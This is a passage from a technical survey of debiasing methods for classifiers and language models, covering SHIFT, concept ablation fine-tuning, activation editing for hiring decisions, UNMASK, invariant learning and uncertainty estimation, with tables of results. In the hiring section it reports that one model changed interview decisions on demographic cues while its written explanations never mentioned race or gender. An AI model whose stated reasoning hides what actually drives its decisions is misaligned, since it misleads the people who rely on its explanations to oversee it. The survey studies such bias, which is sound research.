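Many of the 67 features simply detect gendered pronouns or names, so a developer may not need an autoencoder to find them. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, removed pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained an ordinary classifier on Pythia-70M's activations. With activations from an early layer, the classifier's accuracy was 93.7% overall and 89.2% in the worst group, slightly better than SHIFT with retraining. With the layer that Marks and colleagues had used, its overall accuracy was 86.5%, two percentage points below SHIFT without retraining.

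Another run of SHIFT left alone the features of the word embeddings, which are the closest to individual words. Accuracy was 84%, and worst-group accuracy was 58.5%, compared with 76.0% when those features were switched off too. The original classifier's worst-group accuracy was 24.4%, so switching off features deeper in the model did help. But about a third of the full method's improvement in the worst group depended on something close to deleting words.

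The same post concludes that the task is too simple to validate SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method. That seems right, because a developer must already know that gender is the problem to delete gendered words, whereas SHIFT could in principle expose a shortcut that nobody had suspected. Testing that would require a shortcut unknown to the person who inspects the features.

### Other dictionaries and larger models

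*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for comparing sparse autoencoders, turns SHIFT into an automatic benchmark. It uses pairs of occupations from the biographies, and also Amazon reviews, and selects features by how much they contribute to a classifier's predictions. The score is

(accuracy after switching off − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy).

By this formula, the professor-and-nurse results give 0.86 for SHIFT and 1.00 with retraining. For worst-group accuracy, it gives 0.76 and 0.96, so a method with a perfect score can still leave one group at a disadvantage.

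The autoencoder matters because SHIFT can switch off only the features in its dictionary. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) retrained the dictionaries on 8 million tokens of text similar to five of the biographies. Worst-group accuracy on the professor-and-nurse test rose from 76.0% to 88.5% when the final layer was not retrained, but only from 89.0% to 89.5% when it was.

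The two scores behind the 12.5-point gain were obtained differently. Muhamed and colleagues selected features using labels from balanced data and tried different numbers of them, while their baseline scores are identical to those Marks and colleagues obtained with human judgement. The 88.5% is also inconsistent with the other two scores in its row, which allow at most 86.8%. The result with dictionaries cut to an eighth of their size is more convincing. SHIFT then reached 48.6% in the worst group with general-purpose dictionaries and 78.8% with specialised ones. Retraining the final layer didn't close the gap, so a poor dictionary can evidently make the method fail.

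Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, replace SHIFT's search for influential features with a cheaper one. Their method, CircuitLasso, averages the autoencoder features of one layer over each biography and fits a linear classifier to them by minimising

prediction loss + λ Σᵢ |*a*ᵢ|,

where *a*ᵢ is the weight on feature *i*. The penalty pushes most weights towards zero. A person then inspects the features with the largest weights and sets the gendered ones to zero. SHIFT converts the edited features back into activations before classifying, but CircuitLasso feeds them straight to the classifier.

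The researchers tested both methods on Pythia-70M and on two larger Google models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They also included concept bottleneck probing, which measures each biography's similarity to 20 keywords, such as "hospital", "patient", "tenure" and "dissertation", and trains a classifier on those 20 numbers alone. Each cell below gives overall accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, on the balanced test. All Pythia scores except CircuitLasso's come from Marks and colleagues.

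| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% / 24.4% | 69.6% / 4.1% | 70.8% / 23.4% |
| Twenty keywords | 83.3% / 67.7% | 90.1% / 86.8% | 94.7% / 91.5% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% / 76.0% | 72.8% / 43.7% | 77.1% / 67.9% |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1% / 89.0% | 94.2% / 92.4% | 96.0% / 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5% / 75.8% | 77.5% / 50.5% | 81.5% / 69.8% |
| CircuitLasso, retrained | 94.2% / 88.7% | 95.1% / 92.9% | 96.9% / 91.5% |
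| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% / 91.9% | 95.1% / 91.7% | 95.7% / 90.5% |

Using larger models hardly reduced the original classifiers' dependence on gender. On Gemma-2-2B, the original classifier almost always misclassified one of the four groups. A more capable model does not stop a classifier from relying on a shortcut that the training data fully support.

On the larger models, switching off features worked well only when the final layer was also retrained. SHIFT raised accuracy on Gemma-2-2B by only 3.2 points, to 72.8%, and retraining the final layer then raised it to 94.2%. The information about occupation must have survived the edit, because the final layer could not otherwise have recovered it, but the old weights no longer suited the edited activations. Someone who judged the method without retraining would wrongly conclude that removing gender had destroyed the classifier's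 ability to recognise occupations.

CircuitLasso's advantage is mainly speed. It found the features in 37 seconds on Pythia-70M, compared with 258 for SHIFT, and in 107 seconds on Gemma-2-9B, the largest model, compared with 908. These times exclude the human inspection of the selected features, which numbered 41 to 59 for CircuitLasso and 49 to 71 for SHIFT. With retraining, CircuitLasso's accuracy was about one point higher than SHIFT's on all three models, but the scores have no error bars, and Yin and colleagues claim only comparable accuracy with less computing.

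On the largest model, the keyword method had the same worst-group accuracy as retrained CircuitLasso and was 2.2 points less accurate overall, and nobody had to inspect any features. It works when the developer can list words that describe the task, which is easy for classifying nurses and professors but may be much harder for detecting toxicity.

Some applications need a model that can still recognise gender, for example to translate pronouns correctly. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) tested whether switching off features in Gemma-2-9B could remove stereotypes without removing that ability. Switching off features chosen for their influence on the model's answers reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions, and the model could still recognise demographic groups from names. For stereotypes about education, choosing features by correlation worked better.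 These results support the idea that a model can encode an attribute without using it, but recognising groups from names is a different task from classifying people by occupation.

### Removing directions during fine-tuning

SHIFT edits a classifier that has already learned the shortcut, whereas concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) is meant to prevent a model from learning it. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (Casademunt et al., 2025; published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) describes the method. A developer looks for interpretable directions in the model's activations and picks those that represent unwanted concepts. Linear projection then removes those directions throughout fine-tuning, so the model has to learn the task without them.

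The researchers found directions using sparse autoencoders or principal component analysis, which identifies the directions along which activations vary most. They used only the training data and the fine-tuned model's answers to generic prompts, with no examples from the test distribution.

In the gender experiment, the model must complete a sentence with the pronoun that fits grammatically. All the training examples contain the same link between gender and profession, which the model should ignore. The link is reversed in the test data, which is a harsher correlation shift than SHIFT's balanced test.

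Ordinary fine-tuning failed this test. The researchers ran the same kind of experiment on double multiple-choice tasks, in which each prompt contains two questions with two sets of answers, on topics such as sports, sentiment and grammar, and the model has to learn to ignore one question. Ordinary fine-tuning also failed on most of these. Across the gender and double-question tasks, CAFT improved accuracy on the reversed data, in some cases from near 0% to near 100%. Autoencoder features worked better than principal components on these tasks.

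CAFT did not work on every pair of questions. In one failure, the model had to tell a question about subject–verb agreement from one about pronouns. Both concern grammar, and the researchers had difficulty isolating features that belonged to only one. Gender and occupation could cause the same difficulty when a feature responds to both, as one for "midwife" might.

Even a clean removal doesn't determine what the model learns instead. If the chosen directions capture only part of a concept, the model can still learn to use the rest, and it may also adopt another shortcut that nobody looked for. Choosing the directions also takes a lot of manual work. Casademunt and colleagues reduced this work by having a language model interpret the directions, but the results were worse than with human interpretation. They also note that adding examples of the desired behaviour to the training data may well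 work better when a developer can do so. For the professor-and-nurse task, those examples would include male nurses.

### Hiring decisions

Unlike the tasks in the experiments so far, deciding whom to interview usually has no correct answer, which changes what researchers can measure. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models real résumés from information technology and asked whether to interview each candidate. They changed the candidate's name to signal race and gender and compared the interview rates.

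With simple prompts that warned against discrimination, the rates for Black and white candidates differed by less than two percentage points in the open models. Adding realistic detail, such as the company's name and location and a description of its culture, brought the bias back despite the same warnings. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points. Commercial models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Where bias appeared, it consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

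The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, and its explanations never mentioned race or gender.

For open models, Karvonen and Marks edited the activations. They took the gender and race directions from synthetic texts, not from the résumés. These texts came from 116 short scenarios written by a language model, about decisions such as hiring or granting credit, in versions that differed only in the person's race and gender. For each layer, they subtracted the average activation of one group from that of the other, divided each dimension by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length 1. With *u* as that direction and *b* as the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along it, the edit changes every activation *v* to

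*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*.

If men average 3 along the direction and women average 1, everyone moves to 2. Setting the value to zero, as an ordinary projection does, would move everyone far from both groups. That simpler edit worked on Gemma-2 and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The midpoint edit may not remove all linear information about gender, because dividing by the standard deviations can tilt *u* away from the true difference between the groups. The edit is meant to stop gender and race from influencing decisions.

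The edit reduced the gaps in interview rates to under one point in most cases and under 2.5 points in all. It also worked when the résumés had no names but mentioned membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse. The directions came from invented scenarios in which names signalled race, so the reduction in reliance carried over to real résumés and to a different kind of cue. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025) describes a way to find a gender direction without labelled examples, which could make such a dataset unnecessary.

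Karvonen and Marks checked for damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Mistral Small 24B and Gemma-2 27B each lost less than half a point, and Gemma-3 27B lost 1.1 points. The smaller Gemma-3 12B lost the most, falling from 73.2% to 69.5%.

These scores for general knowledge and reasoning show that the edit did little harm to three of the models and some harm to the fourth, but they don't measure how well any of them selects candidates. The closest measure is the share of candidates accepted, which changed by at most 1.8 points in settings where the models had shown no bias. A model could keep that share constant and still accept different people, so stable acceptance rates are not evidence of stable accuracy.

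The gap in interview rates still implies a minimum error rate for the biased decisions. Two résumés that differ only in the name should get the same decision. If interview rates differ by 11 points, at least 11% of such pairs get different decisions, and one decision in each of those pairs must be wrong. The error rate across all résumés is therefore at least 5.5%. Reducing the gap to one point lowers that minimum to 0.5%. The actual error rate could have risen or fallen, because a model can treat both versions of a résumé alike and be wrong about both.

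### Salary, employment and credit

Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Meets Extrinsic Fairness*, measured the accuracy of the decisions themselves. They used public datasets with known correct answers, and predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000, has a job, or is a good credit risk. They turned each record into short statements for a language model, such as "hours-per-week is 46" and "sex is male".

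They compared two ways of reducing gender bias. Counterfactual augmentation adds a copy of every training record with the sex changed. Concept unlearning alters the language model before it sees any of the records. It uses questions such as "Who are wealthy?", each with a stereotyped answer and its opposite, and minimises

λ₁ log *p*ₛ − λ₂ log *p*ₐ + λ₃(*p*ₛ − *p*ₐ)² + λ₄ × drift,

where *p*ₛ and *p*ₐ are the probabilities of the stereotyped answer and its opposite. The first two terms make the stereotype less likely and its opposite more likely. The squared term keeps the two close, because without it training can simply reverse the bias. "Drift" measures how far the model's answers to unrelated questions move from the original ones.

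The table shows results for logistic regressions trained on the language models' embeddings. Each cell gives the range of accuracy across three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B and Phi-3 Mini). The figures in brackets are the difference between men and women in the share of positive predictions, in percentage points.

| Task | No debiasing | Augmentation | Unlearning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
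| Employment | 74.7–75.7% (7.1–8.4) | 76.3–77.0% (6.1–8.0) | 75.1–75.7% (5.4–7.1) | 76.6–77.1% (1.4–1.6) |
| Salary | 81.7–82.2% (30.2–30.3) | 81.5–82.0% (29.1–29.8) | 82.0–82.2% (29.9–30.2) | 81.6–82.1% (28.8–30.1) |
| Credit | 79.5–81.6% (3.8–7.9) | 70.5–74.1% (1.2–4.0) | 79.8–81.0% (2.4–7.3) | 70.0–73.0% (1.7–8.5) |

Unlearning alone hardly changed accuracy on any of the three tasks. For salary, it also hardly changed the difference between men and women, so the stable accuracy there doesn't show that a model can stop relying on gender without losing accuracy. The clearest success was for employment, where combining unlearning with augmentation nearly eliminated the difference and accuracy rose by more than a point. Most of that rise came from augmentation.

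According to the abstract, unlearning improves this measure by up to 82% without compromising accuracy. That figure compares unlearning plus augmentation against augmentation alone, for Llama on the employment task. Unlearning alone reduced the same model's difference between men and women from 8.4 to 7.1 points, or about 15%.

On the credit dataset, augmentation lowered accuracy by 7.5 to 9.8 points, depending on the model. It is hard to see why adding copies that differ only in sex would lower accuracy so much. Arzaghi and colleagues attribute the unclear results on this dataset to its small size and variability. Its standard version has 1,000 applicants, 70% of them good risks, so a classifier that approved everyone would be 70% accurate and treat men and women identically. The augmented classifiers for Llama and Phi-3 were less than one point more accurate than that.

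The researchers also fine-tuned the language models to answer yes or no directly. Unlearning changed accuracy by less than one point on employment and salary, but accuracy on credit fell from 67.3% to 63.7% for Gemma-2 and from 68.0% to 65.5% for Phi-3. For Llama, accuracy on credit rose by 0.9 points, but the difference between men and women grew from 5.0 to 11.8 points. All these credit classifiers scored below the 70% that approving everyone would achieve, so these changes are weak evidence of how debiasing would affect the accuracy of a useful classifier.

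All the scores are averages over three random splits of each dataset into training and test records, so the tests were in-distribution. Each record states the person's sex in a separate field, but the comparison doesn't include the simplest baseline, which would have been to leave that field out.

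## Tests on text from a different source

Developers often want to use a classifier on text from another source, such as a different website or kind of writing, after removing its reliance on gender or race. A brief literature search found no study that removes a protected attribute from a sentiment or occupation classifier and then measures its accuracy on labelled text from a new source. Such a study may exist, because the search did not cover transfer between languages or repeated fine-tuning. The nearest experiments remove something other than a protected attribute, test on text from the same source in different proportions, or run the classifier on new text without checking whether its predictions are correct.

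### From film reviews to tweets

Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT on film reviews from IMDB and measured its accuracy on three other sources: single sentences from film reviews (SST-2), reviews of local businesses (Yelp) and tweets (TweetEval). All three have sentiment labels, so this is a valid test of accuracy under domain shift. But they removed surface patterns that the model did not use, according to their method, UNMASK, and none of these patterns named a protected attribute.

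UNMASK decides whether a model uses a cue in five steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads unlabelled training texts and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that is true or false for any text.
2. A statistical filter keeps the patterns that go with one label in two separate parts of the training data.
3. A screening test looks at texts where the pattern is present but the label is a different one, and checks whether the model still tends to predict the associated label.
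4. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label.
5. The model counts as using the pattern if the edits lower the probability of the associated label by more than three percentage points on average, and the drop is statistically significant.

On IMDB, the filter returned ten patterns, such as the presence of "awesome" or "terrible". Eight occurred often enough to test. Removing them changed the model's probabilities by an average of 0.7 points, so UNMASK classed none of them as used by the model.

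Ravuru and Srivastava debiased the model against those eight patterns anyway. One of their methods was deep feature reweighting. For each pattern, it groups the training texts by label and by whether the pattern is present, cuts the groups to equal size, and retrains only the network's last layer on them. In that data, "terrible" is as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. They also tried SCER, which penalizes cue directions in the embeddings during training, and LEACE.

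| Method | IMDB (same source) | SST-2 | Yelp | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.1% | 87.8% | 91.4% | 79.0% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 91.9% | 89.0% | 90.7% | 75.3% |
| SCER | 92.0% | 87.6% | 91.8% | 80.1% |
| LEACE | 72.2% | 84.2% | 79.9% | 62.8% |

These figures come from one training run per method, so small differences mean little. The SST-2 scores all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 872, the size of that dataset's public validation set, so the 1.1-point gain from reweighting amounts to ten more sentences classified correctly.

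The reweighted classifier lost 3.7 points on tweets but 0.2 points on IMDB, so someone who had tested it only on IMDB would have concluded that accuracy was preserved. Text length could explain the difference, because a long review contains many words that express the same opinion, while a tweet may contain only one. But SST-2's sentences are also short, averaging 19 tokens, and accuracy did not fall on them.

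"Not used" also has a narrow meaning here, because the edits keep the review's sentiment. They test whether the model needs a particular word when the rest of the review still makes the opinion clear, so they don't show that the model ignores sentiment words. LEACE lowered accuracy on IMDB by 20 points because erasing the directions that predict such words also erases much of the sentiment information.

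For protected attributes, the experiment suggests only that a classifier that keeps its accuracy on the original source may still gain accuracy on one new source and lose it on another.

### A gain under one shift and none under another

Another experiment in the same paper involves cues that the model did use. BERT had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. It relied on word overlap, treating sentences that share many words as if one followed from the other.

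Product of experts, one of the debiasing methods, trains the main model together with a simple model that is given only the cues. The simple model accounts for whatever the cues can predict, so the main model gains less from learning them. Accuracy on test pairs like the training data fell from 84.6% to 83.7%. On HANS, a set of artificial pairs in which word overlap is misleading, accuracy rose from 52.4% to 63.8%. On SNLI, a separate collection of ordinary sentence pairs, it went from 80.1% to 80.2%.

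Word overlap does not predict the label in HANS, while SNLI draws its text from a different source. Removing the cue greatly improved accuracy on HANS but made no difference on SNLI, presumably because word overlap is about as useful for predicting labels in SNLI as in the training data. A gain on a rebalanced test set is therefore weak evidence that accuracy will improve on new text. These results are averages over three training runs, so they are more reliable than the sentiment results.

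### Hate speech across datasets

Work on hate speech comes closest to the missing test, because researchers have reduced a classifier's reliance on the names of groups and then tested it on text from a different source. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) measured how much words such as "gay" and "black" contributed to a BERT classifier's decisions and penalised that contribution during training, so that the classifier would learn more from the context. They report that their method produced fewer false alarms on text from other sources than the methods they compared it with, and performed equally well or better on the original source.

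Fewer false alarms are desirable, but accuracy depends on missed abuse too. Masking identity terms also made Khani and Liang's classifier miss more abuse, and a classifier that raises fewer false alarms on a new source may do the same.

Bose, Aletras and colleagues (2022) observe in *Dynamically Refined Regularization for Improving Cross-corpora Hate Speech Detection* that hate-speech classifiers perform much worse on datasets other than the one they were trained on. They attribute this to words that are associated with the hate label in one dataset but are not themselves hateful. Earlier methods penalised reliance on a fixed list of such words. Bose and colleagues instead find the words automatically from their influence on the classifier, and update the list during training. Their method improved performance across datasets, both alone and combined with fixed lists.

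Such a list can include words that don't name protected groups, such as words about a topic that happened to attract hateful posts during data collection. So the result shows that removing source-specific cues can help on a new source, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from removing cues to religion or race.

Hate speech detection may differ from occupation classification because the name of a group can be common in hateful posts on one site and in news reports on another, so how well the name predicts hate speech depends on the source. Most nurses, however, are women on almost any website, so relying on gender would keep improving a classifier's accuracy across many sources.

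### Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments

The toxicity experiments on CivilComments use training and test comments from the same source, even though the dataset belongs to WILDS, a collection that Koh and colleagues assembled to study changed conditions. Only the measure changes, from average accuracy to accuracy on the group for which the classifier is least accurate.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied UNMASK to about 269,000 of these comments without using any demographic labels. It found ten patterns, and the edits indicated that BERT and RoBERTa used all of them. Six contain words for groups, and together they cover all eight of the dataset's demographic identities except "male" and "female". Deep feature reweighting with these patterns raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. BERT's average accuracy fell by 1.6 points. The 70.1% in the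 paper's abstract is an earlier result that Kirichenko and colleagues obtained with hand-labelled groups.

The comparison with simpler ways of finding patterns makes the cause of this gain less clear:

| Patterns used to form the groups (BERT) | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 59.0% | 92.6% |
| Ten words most associated with a label | 64.8% | 90.4% |
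| Associated words that passed UNMASK's filter | 68.2% | 90.5% |
| Language model's suggestions, unfiltered | 65.1% | 89.7% |
| UNMASK | 71.8% | 91.0% |

The ten words in the second row are all insults, and none names a demographic group. Balancing the data on them still raised worst-group accuracy by almost six points, although that figure varied by about seven points between runs.

One likely reason is that every version of the method retrains the last layer on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, while only about 11% of the original comments are toxic. This makes the classifier flag more comments. The ordinary classifier did worst on toxic comments about Christians, so its main weakness was missing abuse, and flagging more comments would help with that whatever the patterns were. Lowering the ordinary classifier's cut-off might have produced some of the same gain. UNMASK's lead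 of 3.7 points over the best alternative is better evidence that the identity patterns matter.

One of UNMASK's ten patterns is insults such as "idiot". It is odd to call them spurious cues, since an insult is often what makes a comment toxic.

With product of experts, the same patterns mostly moved errors from some groups to others. Average accuracy over the 16 combinations of label and identity was 77.6%, compared with 77.7% for ordinary training. For each of the eight identities, UNMASK's version did better on harmless comments and worse on toxic ones than the simpler ways of finding patterns.

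### Invariant learning with a reversed correlation

Invariant risk minimisation, the method introduced with the coloured digits, trains a model to use features whose link to the label is the same in several sets of training data, called environments. Adragna, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, applied it to toxicity. They drew all their environments, including the test environment, from Civil Comments, a collection of comments on news articles, so they did not test on text from a different source. In each environment, half the comments were toxic and half were about a given group, such as Muslims. Mention of the group agreed with the toxicity label in 80% of comments in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment, which is a severe correlation shift.

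The method minimises

Σₑ [*R*ₑ(Φ) + λ(d*R*ₑ(*w*Φ)/d*w*)²], with the derivative taken at *w* = 1.

Here *R*ₑ is the loss in environment *e*, Φ is the classifier's score, and *w* is a number that scales the score up or down. The penalty is zero only if rescaling the score could not reduce the loss in any environment. A classifier that looked only at whether a comment mentions the group should give comments that mention it a toxicity probability of 0.8 in the first environment and 0.9 in the second. No single score is right for both, so the penalty discourages using the cue at all.

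Adragna and colleagues trained logistic regressions on sentence embeddings, with and without the penalty. The first two columns of results below are theirs. The last column is calculated from those two, assuming that only the proportions differ between environments. Each cell gives accuracy with ordinary training, then with invariant learning.

| Group | Same proportions as training | Reversed correlation | Implied for balanced comments |
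|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85.3% → 80.6% | 48.2% → 58.1% | 68% → 70% |
| Muslim | 84.7% → 81.1% | 48.6% → 57.0% | 68% → 70% |
| LGBTQ | 84.4% → 78.7% | 55.7% → 60.5% | 71% → 70% |
| Neurodiverse | 83.0% → 80.3% | 63.0% → 62.5% | 74% → 72% |

Invariant learning gained up to ten points when the correlation was reversed. On balanced comments, it would gain about two points for two of the groups and lose one or two for the others. Even with the gains under reversal, the classifier was still far below the 80% that the researchers estimate a fully invariant one could reach, and not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers also chose the settings for both methods partly by accuracy in the test environment, which a developer could not do for an unknown source.

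The stable feature that invariant learning found in place of identity was apparently the length of the comment. Adragna and colleagues repeated the experiment with two simpler embeddings and gave the classifiers an explicit marker for the group. One embedding added up the vectors of all the words in a comment, so longer comments tended to get larger numbers. The other took the average, which removes most of the information about length. Invariant learning was 62.3% accurate under the reversed correlation when it used sums, but only 50% accurate in every environment when it used averages.

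Comment length predicts toxicity about equally well in all three environments because they all come from the same comment sections. Adragna and colleagues point out that it would probably work less well on Twitter, which limits post length. So a classifier can stop relying on a protected attribute, do better when that attribute's correlation with toxicity reverses, and still depend on a feature that fails on another website. Drawing the training environments from several websites could allow the method to exclude length as well.

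### Several domains, but no transfer between them

A paper may cover several domains without testing any classifier outside the domain it was trained on. In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used four communities from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange: Stack Overflow, Mathematics, Super User and English. Their classifiers predict whether other users found an answer helpful. In the main experiments, they trained and tested each classifier within one community.

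Their method, H-SAL, adapts SAL to data without labels for the protected attribute. It uses the short self-descriptions in users' profiles, which often mention a place, an employer or a native language. H-SAL averages *xh*ᵀ over the training data, where *x* is the embedding of a question and answer and *h* is the embedding of the author's self-description. It then removes the directions in *x* that covary most with *h*, as SAL does with explicit labels.

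The main experiments remove 50 directions, whereas SAL removes only as many as the explicit labels require. The table shows results for the author's country, averaged over embeddings from BERT, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The gap, in percentage points, is twice the standard deviation of the recognition rates across five countries, combined over helpful and unhelpful answers.

| Community | Accuracy: none / SAL / H-SAL | Gap: none / SAL / H-SAL |
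|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 67.4% / 66.8% / 65.1% | 11.5 / 3.4 / 2.0 |
| Mathematics | 61.0% / 60.9% / 57.1% | 9.7 / 7.1 / 4.2 |
| Super User | 63.4% / 63.1% / 62.5% | 7.0 / 3.0 / 3.5 |
| English | 59.3% / 59.5% / 57.8% | 10.1 / 9.8 / 9.4 |

Across all five attributes in the study (display name, gender, country, reputation and engagement), H-SAL lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 3.9 points. Half the answers are helpful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the 3.9-point loss on Mathematics is more than a third of the classifier's original advantage over guessing. Guessing would also produce no gap, so some of the narrowing may come from weaker predictions.

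Unlike a random split, this test has no author in both the training and the test data, so the classifier can't gain accuracy by recognising authors it was trained on. New authors in a familiar community are still a much smaller change than a new community. The dataset could be used to test on a new community, since all four communities have the same kind of label, though an answer needs a score of 3 to count as helpful in English and only 2 in the others.

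Leteno and colleagues use data from another source only to train the separate network that predicts the protected attribute. That data came from a set of 8,640 synthetic sentences and a set of 2,700 generated descriptions of people. When it was similar to the task classifier's training data, accuracy and fairness were about the same as when both networks learned from one dataset. This result doesn't show how the task classifier would perform on text from a new source.

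### Knowing when to abstain

On unfamiliar text, it matters whether a classifier is less confident when it is wrong. In selective classification, the classifier abstains when it is unsure and passes the text to a person. Kuzmin, Vazhentsev and colleagues tested how debiasing affects selective classification in *Uncertainty Estimation for Debiased Models* (2023). They used the tweets in two dialects and the biographies of people in nine common occupations other than professor.

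Abstention is scored by ranking the test texts by the classifier's uncertainty and calculating the error rate among the most certain 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. The area under the resulting curve is small if the errors are concentrated among the uncertain texts. Two equally accurate classifiers can differ widely on this measure if one is as confident in its mistakes as in its correct answers.

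Kuzmin and colleagues tested each classifier on data with the same link between group and label as the training data, and on data without that link. The table gives accuracy and, in brackets, the change in the area compared with ordinary training. A positive number means worse abstention. The uncertainty score combines a text's distance from the training data with its closeness to the boundary between two labels. The figures are for BERTweet, a version of BERT for tweets, and for BERT on the biographies.

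| Method | Tweets, skewed | Tweets, balanced | Biographies, skewed | Biographies, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.5% | 72.5% | 89.7% | 89.1% |
| Reweighting | 79.0% (+28%) | 76.3% (−27%) | 89.5% (+2%) | 89.2% (0%) |
| Adversarial training | 77.9% (+68%) | 76.3% (−15%) | 89.4% (+11%) | 89.3% (+4%) |
| Penalty on loss differences | 78.5% (+43%) | 76.9% (−21%) | 89.0% (+42%) | 88.7% (+39%) |
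| INLP | 72.6% (+124%) | 64.3% (+61%) | 89.5% (+5%) | 88.9% (+10%) |

On skewed data, debiasing harmed abstention more than accuracy. The penalty on loss differences cost 0.7 points of accuracy on the biographies and made the area 42% larger. Comparing those two numbers directly exaggerates the contrast, because more errors increase the area even if the classifier ranks its answers as well as before. But the share of errors rose only from 10.3% to 11.0%, or by about 7%, so most of the deterioration must come from poorer ranking. For reweighting on the skewed tweets, errors rose by 20% and the area by 28%, which leaves much less to explain. (INLP's results on tweets varied so much between runs that its averages there are unreliable.)

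On balanced tweets, every method except INLP improved both accuracy and abstention. Kuzmin and colleagues derive when debiasing should lower accuracy. If it lowers one group's recognition rate within a class by 10 points and raises the other's by 30, accuracy falls only if the class has more than three times as many examples from the first group as from the second.

When occupation classifiers were tested on the biographies under a correlation shift, removing their reliance on gender had almost no effect on accuracy in either direction. This may be partly because of how Kuzmin and colleagues balanced the test data. They discarded biographies until each occupation had as many women as men, which cut nurses from 9.4% of the test set to 2.6% and surgeons from 6.8% to 3.7%. The occupations where gender is most informative therefore have little weight in the average accuracy on the balanced test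 set.

Abstaining can also change which method is fairest. Kuzmin and colleagues replaced the least certain predictions with the correct labels, as if a person had handled those texts. Before any replacement, the biography classifier trained with the loss penalty had recognition rates about as equal as the other debiased classifiers did. After they replaced 15% of predictions, it was less fair than the classifier trained in the ordinary way. Reweighting stayed among the fairest methods at most replacement rates, and the researchers recommend it for abstention as well.

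### Recognising unfamiliar text

Uncertainty can also be used to detect texts that are unlike anything in the training data. Kuzmin and colleagues mixed their test texts with film reviews from IMDB and SST-2, newsgroup posts, short questions, and sentences from a translation dataset. They used AUC to measure how well the uncertainty score detected the outside texts, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

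The simplest score is the probability that the classifier assigns to its predicted label. This score had an AUC of 76.6 for the ordinary tweet classifier. Every debiasing method lowered the AUC, to between 59.8 for INLP and 74.0 for the penalty on loss differences. For the biographies, the ordinary classifier's AUC was 91.6, and only the loss penalty (87.7) and INLP (89.8) lowered it by more than half a point. Debiasing may therefore make a classifier's confidence a less reliable sign that a text is unfamiliar.

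The remedy is a different score, deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), which does not use the classifier's prediction. It estimates how densely the training texts fill each region of the representation, and treats a text in a sparse region as unfamiliar. With ordinary training, its AUC was 95.4 on the tweets and 93.8 on the biographies. With reweighting, it was no lower, at 95.9 and 95.5. But the loss penalty still lowered DDU's AUC on the tweets to 85.3.

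DDU cannot replace the other scores for catching mistakes on familiar text. On the skewed biographies, the ordinary classifier's area was almost twice as large with DDU as with the hybrid score. A developer would need DDU to spot foreign text and another score to decide when to abstain on the rest.

### What the missing experiment would need

Kuzmin and colleagues had tweet classifiers with and without debiasing, and film reviews from IMDB and SST-2 with sentiment labels, but they used the reviews only to test detection. With little extra work, they could have measured accuracy on a new source by treating "happy" as positive and "sad" as negative and comparing the classifiers' predictions with the labels. NLPGuard's company reviews had no toxicity labels, so measuring accuracy on them would have taken more work.

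For sentiment, some new sources are too easy to be a useful test of debiasing. BERT trained on IMDB lost only 0.7 points on Yelp, which leaves little room for debiasing to help. It lost 13 points on tweets, so tweets are a more demanding test.

For occupation classifiers, a new source would probably change both the writing style and the link between gender and occupation. A debiased classifier might do better than an ordinary one on a set of CVs only because more of the surgeons were women, and not because it was better suited to the way people write CVs. Reporting both classifiers' accuracy separately for men and women in each occupation, on both the biographies and the CVs, would separate the two effects.
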